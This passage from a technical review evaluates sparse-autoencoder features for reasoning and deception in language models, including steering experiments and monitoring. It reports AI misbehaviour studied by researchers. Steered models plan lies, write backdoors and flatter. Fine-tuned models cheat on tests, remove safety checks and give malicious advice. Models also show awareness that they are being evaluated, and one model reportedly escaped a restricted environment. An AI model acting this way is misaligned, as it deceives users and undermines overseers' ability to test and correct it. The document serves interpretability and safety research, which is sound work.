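Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with each of their top three candidates for mathematics, using the same formula and strength as Galichin and colleagues. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three candidates. Guessing would give 25%, since each question has four options, so the two candidates that scored below this probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all. On AIME, one candidate made no difference and the others reduced accuracy from 26.7% to 20% and 10%.

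This is weak evidence about whether the latents represent reasoning. Adding too much of any direction can disrupt a model, and Galichin and colleagues chose a strength of 2 after trying several on their own model. Ma and colleagues don't rely on the result either, because they consider steering a poor test of what a feature encodes.

### How much the counterexamples refute

The experiments are good evidence that a high Cohen's $d$ is not enough to call a latent a reasoning feature. They are less decisive about whether any of the candidates is related to reasoning.

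Part of the difficulty is the definition. A latent that fires on "wait" might also fire when the model is reconsidering, and Ma and colleagues say that their results don't exclude such mixed features. Some evidence suggests that signals connected with reflection carry information about the model's state. *ReflCtrl* (2025) studies a direction for reflection obtained without an SAE. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a classifier based on this direction was somewhat better at predicting whether the model's answers were correct than one based on the final layer's activations (0.77 versus 0.74, where guessing scores 0.5). Across 50,456 pairs of consecutive steps, the model was also less certain of its next token in steps just before a reflection. An SAE latent for this direction that also fired on a stray "wait" would fail the test while still tracking the model's uncertainty.

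The counterexamples also depend on what counts as reasoning. One supposedly non-reasoning text begins "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately". Another sets out an approach to reviewing a novel, starting with the author's objectives. Both are plans, so a feature for planning should fire on them. Some of the paraphrases have the opposite problem. In one original, the writer considers which areas of AI to discuss, but the paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly. A feature for deliberation should not fire on that paraphrase. Gemini both wrote the cases and gave the verdict, so nobody independent of the search decided which cases were fair.

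A determined search will find mistakes in almost any classifier. Gemini could make 50 attempts of each kind and needed only three successes, so a latent that was wrong on 6% of the texts written to fool it would fail on average. In practice, the latents did much worse. An appendix gives the number of rounds for 153 latents (without explaining why it isn't 248), and three quarters of the searches ended within two rounds. For those latents, at least three in ten attempts of each kind succeeded. This is the strongest evidence for the paper's conclusion, and reporting failure rates for each latent would have made it stronger.

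The experiments lack a positive control, such as running the same search on the widely accepted feature for Arabic script. If Gemini had rejected that feature too, the result of zero out of 374 would be better evidence of a problem with the test than of a lack of reasoning features. The injection experiment also lacks a baseline. It inserts the tokens most associated with each latent, which should activate many latents whether or not they have anything to do with reasoning. Comparing the candidates with latents from the middle of the ranking would show whether 45% to 90% is unusual.

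Ma and colleagues used the same SAE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as Galichin and colleagues, but chose their own candidates by Cohen's $d$ instead of testing the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had selected. Among the main configurations, that model had the lowest rate of confident rejections, 14 out of 20 on the mathematics text. All the tests concern single latents, so if reasoning is spread over a group of them, each could fail even though the group would pass.

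#### Later work

The closest reply is from Wang and colleagues, who study the same problem with SAEs trained on longer passages. They fixed the latents and cutoffs before testing and did not tailor the rewritten passages to any latent. This avoids one of the difficulties above, so readers can compare the resulting rates between latents. The latent that detected 66% of the cue-free backtracking passages also shows that at least one kind of reasoning can activate a latent without the usual words.

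*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* proposes using reasoning features as a training signal, adjusting a model's training according to how the features change from sentence to sentence. In some cases where every attempt at a problem gets the same score, it uses the features to supply a substitute reward. If the features mostly tracked stock phrases, this method would train the model to produce those phrases.

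### A protocol for abstract concepts

The same approach can test a candidate for any abstract concept, provided the analyst first says exactly what the latent is supposed to detect. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the right controls depend on the claim. For example, a feature for a grammatical relation should still activate when a word is replaced with a synonym, but a feature for a specific word need not. They consider a label weakly supported if its only evidence is selected examples, and much better supported if it also holds up on difficult negative cases and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

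Suppose an analyst claims that a latent fires on passages where one person deliberately misleads another. The analyst uses crime stories to choose the latent and a cutoff, then fixes both. People who don't know how the latent responds label the test passages, and the analyst drops any passages they disagree on. The invented results below show how many passages out of 100 activate each of two candidate latents.

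| Test passages | Should it fire? | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in new crime stories | Yes | 92 | 78 |
| The same passages, paraphrased | Yes | 55 | 75 |
| The same passages, translated into German | Yes | 30 | 66 |
| Deception without words such as "lie", "trick" or "fraud" | Yes | 8 | 70 |
| Deception in business letters | Yes | 40 | 64 |
| Those words without deception | No | 84 | 12 |
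| Honest mistakes | No | 9 | 41 |
| Random passages | No | 1 | 2 |

Contrastive selection would pick latent A, which has the higher firing rate on crime stories and the lower one on random passages. But A fires on a leaflet about preventing fraud and misses a swindle described in neutral words, so it responds to vocabulary rather than to the concept.

Latent B does much better, and the business letters suggest that it isn't specific to crime stories. This check matters because the choice of text strongly affects which latents rank highest. When Ma and colleagues ranked the latents of one Gemma 3 model and layer on each of their two reasoning datasets, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 latents.

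B may respond to any false statement, including honest mistakes. The analyst can check this with statements that are true but misleading, as when a suspect who went out at midnight says "I was at home at eleven". If B does not respond to these, "someone says something false" is a better description than "deception". The analyst then has a more accurate label, which is more useful than only rejecting the original one.

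A latent might fail to activate on the translated passages because the model is weak in that language, so it makes sense to use a language that the model handles well and to check that it can answer questions about the passages.

#### Precision and recall at every cutoff

The table has equal numbers of each kind of passage, but deception is rare in most text. Suppose a collection of 10,000 passages contains 100 deceptive ones, 200 honest mistakes, 100 with the usual words but no deception, and 9,600 others. At the rates in the table, B fires on 82 of the honest mistakes, 12 of the passages with the usual words but no deception, and 192 of the others. If it also fires on 70 of the deceptive passages, its recall (the share of deceptive passages that it finds) is 70%, but its precision (the share of firings that are correct) is only 20%, or 70 of 356.

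Raising the cutoff changes both, as in this invented continuation:

| Activation above | Deceptive passages | Other passages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 286 | 20% | 70% |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 50% | 45% |
| 6 | 12 | 1 | 92% | 12% |

As with the Arabic feature, the strongest activations alone would make B look almost perfect, so the analyst should report the whole range.

Rare concepts also require large negative sets. If a latent never fires on 100 random passages, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. In the collection above, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms, compared with at most 100 correct detections.

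An analyst who tests many candidates and reports the best one needs to confirm it on fresh passages, because some candidates will do well by luck. It also helps to run the tests on a few controls, such as latents from a randomly initialised SAE. According to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, other researchers found that random features can do about as well as trained SAEs on tests of interpretability, prediction and editing. If a latent from the random SAE does as well as B, then B's result is not evidence that training found a concept.

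#### From mention to enactment

All of these passages mention deception, so a latent that passed every test could still be inactive when the model itself deceives someone. To test for enacted deception, the analyst has to vary the circumstances while keeping the words fixed, which the earlier example of the coding assistant's report allows. In the log, either all the tests passed or two failed, and the assistant reports either "All the tests pass" or "Two tests failed".

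A latent for failed tests would fire whenever the test log contains failures, even when the assistant reports them honestly. A latent for good news would fire on "All the tests pass" whatever the log shows. A deception latent should fire when the log shows failures and the assistant reports success, but not when the report is accurate. A latent with this pattern might still only detect a mismatch between log and report, which could be an oversight. Distinguishing deception from oversight requires further cases that vary whether the assistant has a reason to mislead.

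### Synthetic data with known concepts

When a latent fails such tests, the analyst can't tell whether the SAE missed the concept or the model never represented it. Synthetic data removes this uncertainty because researchers choose the directions themselves. They mix a few of these directions into each example, train an SAE on the results and compare its write directions with the originals.

Synthetic data with known features can expose failures that are invisible in a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a synthetic experiment with Group Bias Adaptation in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the 128 known features with $K = 20$ but only 23.4% with $K = 50$. In a real model, an analyst would probably see only that the larger $K$ improved the reconstruction.

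Synthetic data could also provide the missing positive control. One could give a concept its own direction, add a cue that accompanies it 90% of the time, and check whether contrastive selection picks the latent for the concept or the one for the cue. Running the counterexample tests on both latents would then show how often the tests reject a genuine feature.

The designer of the data decides what counts as a concept. An SAE can find reasoning if the designer gives it its own direction, but a sparse SAE will mostly lose it if the designer spreads it evenly over hundreds of directions, as Ma and colleagues do in their theorem. Neither result shows which design resembles a language model, so Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the recovery figures as evidence of how sensitive SAEs are to their settings and warn against using the figures to rank methods for language.

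Networks trained on the board game Othello or on formal languages are somewhat closer to a real model because they learn their own representations, but researchers still know the rules that generated the data. An Othello network must compute which squares each player holds, so an analyst can check a latent against the board. Deception and reasoning have no comparable record to check against, because people first have to agree on which cases count.

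## Abstract features reported in large models

Ma and colleagues ran their counterexample tests on fairly small open models. The strongest evidence that a single latent can represent an abstract concept comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have trained dictionaries with millions of latents on their own commercial models. Their researchers usually support an interpretation by changing a latent while the model runs and seeing how its output changes. Some of these changes were dramatic, but they don't by themselves show what the latent normally does.

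### Features that cross languages, images and code

Templeton and colleagues searched their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries mainly with prompts. They wrote a text related to a concept, looked at the latents most active on it, and used automatic labels to decide which ones to examine further. Many of the most active latents responded to syntax or particular words. To exclude these, the researchers often used several texts about the concept and discarded latents that were also active on contrasting texts.

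If a latent responds to a concept in several languages, it probably represents more than a word. The researchers tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in various languages, after removing any English in brackets. In every example, the feature had the highest average activation of any latent. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. But because the bridge is a concrete thing, these results are stronger evidence that the feature is independent of wording than that it is abstract.

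Code offers a better test of abstraction because one can usually tell exactly whether a piece of code has a given property. One latent fired on a Python variable misspelt as "rihgt". It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, but not on typos in English prose. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of coding errors, though they suspect that other latents represent further kinds. Setting the first latent to a high value on correct code made the model produce a false error message, and setting it to a strongly negative value on faulty code made the model predict what the code would have produced without the bug.

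Another latent fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on `bar` when the code defines `bar` as addition, but not when the code defines it as multiplication. If `bar` only calls another function, the latent fires when that function adds. The name is the same in each case, so the latent must depend on what the model has computed about the function. Activating the latent on code that did no addition made the model behave as if the code added. This is close to the test needed for the coding assistant's report, which keeps the words fixed and varies the circumstances. But addition is easier to test than deception because nobody disputes which functions add.

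Some features respond both to instances of an idea and to discussions of it. The table lists four that the researchers considered relevant to safety. They set the features for unsafe code, secrecy and praise to five times their highest observed activations.

| Feature | What activates it | Effect of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities, and images of people getting past security measures | The model writes C code with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw |
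| Backdoors | Discussions of backdoors in code, and images of hidden cameras | The model writes a backdoor that opens a port and sends user input to it |
| Secrecy | Text about covert operations or acting discreetly | The model plans to lie to the user in a scratchpad, where it reasons before answering |
| Sycophantic praise | Lavish flattery, often of rulers | The model extravagantly praises a user who claims to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |

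The researchers found the unsafe code feature through a more systematic search. They trained a linear classifier on the latents' activity on examples of secure and vulnerable code, and looked for latents that separated the two.

For flattery and insecure code, there is little difference between mentioning the concept and enacting it. A flattering speech is flattery, whoever wrote it. The secrecy feature is more interesting because its examples are about other people's secrets, yet increasing its activation led the model to plan a lie itself.

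Another feature is labeled "treacherous turns". Its strongest examples include a company that changes course after completing an acquisition, an online platform that adds advertising once it dominates the market, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession. The passages have similar plots but different wording, as one would hope for in an abstract feature. But strong examples can make a feature look more specific than it is, as they did for the Arabic script feature.

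#### A false claim to have forgotten

Templeton and colleagues also studied a case in which the model gave a false answer. When they asked it to forget a word, it replied that it had, although the word was still in its input. Among the latents active just before the reply, they found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set this latent to twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and replied that it couldn't forget it. Raising a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

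This shows that changing a single latent can turn a false statement into a true one. It is weaker evidence for a deception feature, because the active latent concerned dilemmas. The model may also have been following an odd request rather than trying to deceive.

Templeton and colleagues caution that their work doesn't show any of these features to be useful for safety. A model trained on many stories of betrayal could be expected to have features for betrayal, so they consider it more important to learn when such features activate. They also found it hard to measure how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its interpretation, and say this gets harder with more abstract features. In the paper's abstract, they add that they lack rigorous ways to evaluate whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

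### Persona features in GPT-4o

A year later, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI started instead with a behaviour and looked for latents that could explain it, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model fine-tuned on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly.

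To find out what fine-tuning had changed, they used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents and $K = 64$. They had trained it on the base model's middle layer, using ordinary pre-training text. They ran the original model $M$ and a fine-tuned model $M_D$ on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and computed the change in each latent's average activation:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i(M_D) - \bar{z}_i(M)$$

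They then took about 1,000 latents with the largest increases and added each one's write direction to the original model's activations. They adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten latents that most strongly produced misaligned answers. They chose these latents before studying the text that activates them.

The latent with the strongest effect responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks (prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training) that ask the model to adopt a persona. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. In the researchers' comparison across training domains, the change in the latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned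 models from the aligned ones.

Many of the ten latents encode properties shared across long stretches of a document, and the individual tokens that activate them have no obvious connection to the concept. So an SAE with millions of latents can learn a persona even though it is trained on single tokens.

Six of the ten latents relate to sarcasm or something close to it, such as satire or scathing reviews. Raising the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while raising a latent for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Calling any one of the ten "the misalignment feature" would therefore be misleading.

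#### Activity before the behaviour appears

A model that writes toxic text will presumably activate a latent for toxic text, so the bad answers could cause the rise in activation rather than result from it. An experiment with mixed training data makes this less likely. When Wang and colleagues made 5% of the fine-tuning examples incorrect, the toxic persona latent became substantially more active, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the incorrect share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

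The toxic persona latent does not track everything that a grader would call misaligned. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave slightly incoherent answers, some of which counted as misaligned, but the latent was not very active in these models. The researchers think this is a different effect.

#### A deception latent that increased false answers

The same study has some of the best evidence about deception. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on automated tests, for example by modifying or skipping them. The model had a misalignment score of 0% on the main test but did worse than a comparison model on three others. It more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, removed safety checks that interfered with its task, and made up facts about events after its training.

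One of the 100 latents whose activation had increased most on these tests responds strongly to conversations in which one character lies to another. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o raised all three scores. It was the second most effective latent at making the model answer confidently when it lacked the necessary tools. The toxic persona latent did not have this effect.

This latent responds to text about deception, and it also affected the model's own false answers. That connects text about deception with the model's own behavior more directly than labels can. But a confident answer given without a tool may be a guess, and the test doesn't show that the model was trying to create a false belief. The latent also increased made-up facts, so it may make false statements more likely in general. Wang and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary.

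#### When the problem is unknown

The researchers also acknowledge that emergent misalignment was a relatively easy case. They already knew about the behaviour, a grader could detect it without much sampling, and they had the same model before and after brief fine-tuning. For the harder case, where an auditor doesn't know what is wrong, they point to a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, in which Anthropic researchers examined a model with a hidden objective.

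Wang and colleagues came closer to that situation by ranking latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor could perhaps have recognised them by reading the text that activates them. But to test their effects by steering, the auditor would have to know which behaviour to measure.

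### Features in system cards

Anthropic also uses features to examine new models and publishes the results in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. One concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5 was that it might behave well partly because it recognised when someone was testing it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that representations of concepts like "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. They were also active when the model processed a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail.

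When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects on staged temptations, like the blackmail emails, and on longer multi-turn audits.

Suppressing features linked to test detection made behaviour worse in some cases, as expected if a model behaves well because it detects tests. But a feature for AI safety may also carry information about how a well-behaved AI acts, so suppressing it could cause misbehaviour even if the model still recognised the test. Remarks about testing also became less frequent, but a model might still suspect a test without mentioning it.

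In another system card, Anthropic reports monitoring feature activations to investigate isolated cases in which a model deceived by omission, for instance by leaving out concerning information about Anthropic. A separate section covers the model's internal conflation of roleplay with deception. If the same features are active during both roleplay and deception, a monitor based on them would raise false alarms whenever the model played a dishonest character.

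Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes using SAEs on a larger scale. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an online summary of the card, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features have labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The summary's *Section 4b* describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from the model's training and monitored features for deception, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring).

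The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses such features alongside incidents involving earlier versions of the model. In one incident, the model escaped from a restricted environment and then posted about the exploit on public websites. Such incidents are useful for checking features because they provide an independent record of the model's actions, though not of its intentions.

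TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports that researchers detected hidden awareness of evaluation in 7.6% of interactions. This figure is hard to interpret without the detector's error rates. If the detector wrongly fired on 5% of interactions in which the model was unaware of a test, most of its detections would be mistakes. Measuring the error rates would require another way to tell when the model was aware of a test and didn't say so.

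### What an edit to a latent changes

Steering experiments are only informative if the edit changes the latent and nothing else. If $e$ is the reconstruction error, then $h = b + Dz + e$. Suppose the researcher changes the latents from $z$ to $z'$. The edit that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe as error-preserving keeps $e$ as it was:

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

Changing a single latent moves the activation only along that latent's write direction. Templeton and colleagues edited Sonnet this way at every token.

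In the Golden Gate example from the beginning, the activation was $(2.0,\ 1.0,\ 0.1)$ and the L1 code was 1.8 for the bridge, 0.8 for tourist attractions and 0 for boasting, so the error is $(0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)$. Switching off the bridge latent with an error-preserving edit gives $(0.2,\ 1.0,\ 0.1)$, which changes only the bridge coordinate. Discarding the error as well gives $(0,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, which also reduces the tourist attraction coordinate and sets the boasting coordinate to zero. If the model then boasted less, one might wrongly conclude that the bridge latent had caused the boasting.

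Even the correct edit leaves 0.2 of the bridge in the activation, because the SAE never captured that part. Switching off a latent therefore doesn't necessarily remove the concept, and if a model still lies after such an edit, it may be using the part the SAE missed.

#### Controls and side effects

Any sufficiently large change to an activation can disturb a model, so Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing a feature with random directions of the same length. Suppose raising a secrecy latent makes a model lie in 30 out of 100 conversations, and random directions of equal length make it lie in 20. Then at most 10 of the 30 lies would be specific to secrecy. A stricter comparison would use other latents from the same dictionary, since later layers may mostly ignore a random direction.

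Another concern is that features may be tested at unnatural strengths. Templeton and colleagues usually had to set features outside the range they had observed in text, typically to between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. They suspect this was necessary because they changed only one feature, whereas related features are normally active together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat a single token indefinitely. An effect that also appears at a value found in real text is better evidence of the feature's normal role.

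Researchers should also measure what else has changed. Wang and colleagues limited the share of incoherent answers, but a model can stay coherent while getting worse at unrelated tasks. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention that constantly amplifying refusal trades the model's usefulness on harmless requests against the intended effect.

#### Switching off latents that are already active

Raising a latent shows what it can do. Switching it off when it is naturally active comes closer to showing what it contributes. Doing this for every active latent is slow, so Templeton and colleagues often estimated the effect first, using a measure called attribution. If $a_i$ is the latent's activation, $w_i$ its write direction and $L$ the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens, the attribution is

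$$A_i = a_i\, w_i \cdot \nabla_h L$$

The gradient $\nabla_h L$ measures how the score difference responds to small changes in the activation. A latent therefore gets a high attribution if it is active and writes in a direction that the later layers are sensitive to.

In one example, the model had to complete "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The two latents that did most to favour "sad" over "happy" represent sadness and a need to be alone. In another, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents that mattered most included ones for Bryant, California and capitals. When the researchers asked about his team's biggest rival instead, the California latent had little effect, so it wasn't just responding to the general subject. They say the Bryant example is somewhat cherry-picked.

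The latents with the largest effect on the model's output were often not the most active. In the two examples that *Scaling Monosemanticity* analyses most fully, the effect of switching off a latent correlated at about 0.8 with its attribution but only 0.12 with its activation. On a prompt about Kobe Bryant, the California latent was only the 97th most active. A search limited to the most active latents may therefore miss those that the model relies on.

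### A successful edit with the wrong explanation

Even a well-controlled edit can mislead, as in Makelov and colleagues' example of a direction that is partly ignored and partly dormant. Lamsiyah and colleagues work through a version of it in an artificial model that has three numbers in its activation. On input A the activation is $h_A = (2, 0, 1)$, and on input B it is $h_B = (0, 0, 0)$. The later layers compute the output by adding the second and third numbers:

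$$g(h) = h_2 + h_3$$

So the output is 1 on A and 0 on B. Only the third number causes this difference, because the first differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero on both inputs.

Now suppose that a researcher has found the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and believes that it represents the concept that distinguishes A from B. A standard test is to copy the activation's component along $v$ from A to B:

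$$h'_B = h_B + v\,v^\top(h_A - h_B) = (1, 1, 0)$$

The output on B is now 1, as it was on A, but the third number is still 0. The edit read the difference from the first number, which the later layers ignore, and wrote half of it into the second, which the model doesn't normally use. The test seems to confirm the researcher's belief even though the concept reached the output by a route that the edit itself created.

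Removing the direction looks equally convincing. Taking the component along $v$ out of $h_A$ leaves $(1, -1, 1)$, and the output falls from 1 to 0. The third number still contributes to the output as usual, but the edit has changed the second to −1, which cancels that contribution. A researcher who saw both results might conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for the output, even though the model doesn't use it at all.

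Testing the components separately reveals the mistake. Copying only the first number from A to B leaves the output at 0. Copying only the second also leaves it at 0, because that number is zero on both inputs. Copying only the third raises the output to 1. In a real model, it is much harder to know how to divide a direction into components. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't claim that trained SAEs generally have this problem.

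The secrecy feature's direction might combine a part that tracks text about secrets with a part that makes the model lie when raised far above its usual level. Both halves of the interpretation would then be correct, but the model wouldn't use the feature when it lies without this intervention. Researchers could also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use a latent, because switching it off may change nothing if the model has several routes to the same answer.

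### How much could selection explain?

The reported successes all involved large models and started from the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues began with a change in behaviour. The evaluation-awareness features stood out because they had grown during training, and the feature for inner conflict was active just before a false reply. By contrast, DeLeeuw and colleagues selected latents by their deception labels and couldn't stop a model from lying. Starting from behaviour plausibly works better because it picks out latents that are active when the model does something, while most labels describe text that people wrote.

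However, this is not a controlled comparison, because the models, dictionaries and kinds of lie were all different, and Templeton and colleagues found most of their features with prompts and labels. Starting from behaviour can also lead to surface cues. For example, the latents that best separated insider trades from refusals concerned securities and trading code.

A search that tests many latents and keeps the most effective will produce some successes regardless of how the latents were chosen. Wang and colleagues kept ten latents out of about 1,000. If 1% of all latents could make GPT-4o malicious when steered strongly enough, 1,000 arbitrary latents would also include about ten. Steering 1,000 latents from lower in the ranking would show how much the initial selection helped. Testing many latents is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because it wouldn't explain why the toxic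 persona latent became active before any misaligned answers appeared.

Some of this selection carries over into later work. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a similar comparison, designed so that changes due only to the subject of the fine-tuning data cancel out. For each subject, it takes the 200 latents with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases, then chooses among them by hand, giving priority to labels about jailbreaks, harmful content, deceptive language and sarcasm because of earlier findings. This is a reasonable way to study features one already believes in, but it makes finding persona-like features again less informative.

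Researchers seldom publish failed searches, so readers usually don't know how many attempts preceded a successful example. Suppose a team tries 20 features at ten strengths each, and each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a convincing change for some irrelevant reason. The chance of at least one such result is 87%. A single striking conversation, such as the one about stopping to smell the roses, is therefore weak evidence.

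Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the addition feature, which responded correctly to the same function name under different definitions. When an interpretation predicts more cases in advance, a search through many latents is less likely to find one that matches them all by chance.

Selecting which examples to report could also make abstract features seem more common than they are. For concrete concepts such as London boroughs, Templeton and colleagues had a complete list to search, so they could report that roughly 60% had features. To estimate a similar rate for abstract concepts, researchers would need to fix a list of concepts in advance and report every search, including those that found nothing.

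## Comparison with probes and other ways of reading a model

Reported successes are hard to judge when researchers choose which concepts to report. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by comparing SAE latents with probes on 113 classification tasks, ranging from recognising basketball players to judging grammar. The probes usually did better. Researchers at Google DeepMind found the same when they tried to detect harmful requests, and the two results persuaded many people that SAEs were less useful than claimed. But a probe can also rely on surface cues, and it can only detect a concept that someone has already thought of.

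### What a probe can check

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* introduces the linear probe as "the dumbest possible technique". In its simplest version, one runs the model on texts about cats, averages the activations and treats the result as the cat direction. Kantamneni and colleagues mainly used logistic regression, which learns a direction $w$ and an offset $c$ from labelled examples. It estimates the probability that the concept is present as

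$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

An SAE computes its latents from $h$, so they can't contain information that $h$ lacks. If a probe on $h$ can distinguish deceptive passages from honest ones and no single latent can, the SAE has either lost the relevant information or divided it among several latents. If the probe also fails, the model may not represent the difference at that layer, and there is less reason to attribute the failure to the SAE.

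An SAE could still do better in practice. A probe has one weight for each of the thousands of numbers in an activation, so with only 20 labelled examples, some direction will nearly always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random. Most such directions are useless on new text. If the SAE already has a suitable latent, the analyst only has to find it and choose a cutoff. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected SAEs to help most when labelled examples were few, unbalanced or partly wrong.

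A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has the concept, because the labels may correlate with something simpler. One of the 113 tasks was to tell text by ChatGPT from text by people. A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.82. The AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The latent fired mostly on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When the researchers ran their logistic regression probe on millions of tokens of ordinary text, it also responded most to punctuation.

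A probe can also combine several of a model's directions into a concept that the model itself doesn't have. Suppose a model has separate directions for requests about weapons, fraud and malware, but none for harmful requests in general. A probe trained on all three can detect them by giving weight to each direction, but it may miss a request about poison. Testing the probe on a new kind of harm would therefore reveal more than testing it on more requests about fraud.

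### Probes and latents on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes (contrastive selection) and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

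The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on separate validation data and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline on the test data would have favored whichever method had more attempts. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

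The researchers also made the task harder by reducing the training set to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, and mislabelling up to half of the training examples. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting, even with few examples, where they had been expected to help. An advantage there would matter a great deal for rare behaviour such as deception.

The last token may be a poor place to look for a concept that occurs earlier in a text. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. But that comparison gave only the SAE access to the whole text. The researchers then added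 a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. It scores a text as

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}$$

where the direction $v$ measures the concept at each token and the direction $q$ determines how much each token counts. With this baseline available, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%.

The choice of baseline may also explain some positive results in other studies. Gallifant and colleagues found an advantage for SAE classifiers on Gemma models, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the comparison used only last-token baselines. They do not attribute the whole disagreement to the choice of baseline, because the two studies also differed in other ways.

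Results on a smaller Gemma model improved slightly with newer SAE designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. The comparison covered eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka SAEs.

#### A latent that knew only English

The researchers also changed the test data for eight tasks, for instance by translating the texts. On the changed data, the SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the test sentences were in French. The researchers then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

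Even a latent for a concept as concrete as a living room can be tied to particular words. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded in other languages. The difference could come from the model, the SAE or the concept. The bridge was probably an easier case because its name is similar in many languages.

#### Grammatical errors and wrong labels

One result was more favourable to SAEs. It concerned grammaticality, which no fixed set of words marks. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent in a million-latent SAE seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, but it often fired on sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical. Many of these sentences were plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, they disagreed with CoLA's labels on 25% of them.

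Kantamneni and colleagues then took the majority vote as correct and looked only at the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled. The single latent did considerably better on these than logistic regression. This comparison favours the latent, because the probe was trained on CoLA's labels and would be expected to do badly where those labels were wrong. On all the sentences together, the latent and the probe were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. It is still impressive that one latent, learned without any labels, could match a trained probe at judging grammar. Looking at where logistic regression disagreed with CoLA also helped the researchers find the mislabelled sentences.

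### Is the gap larger for abstract concepts?

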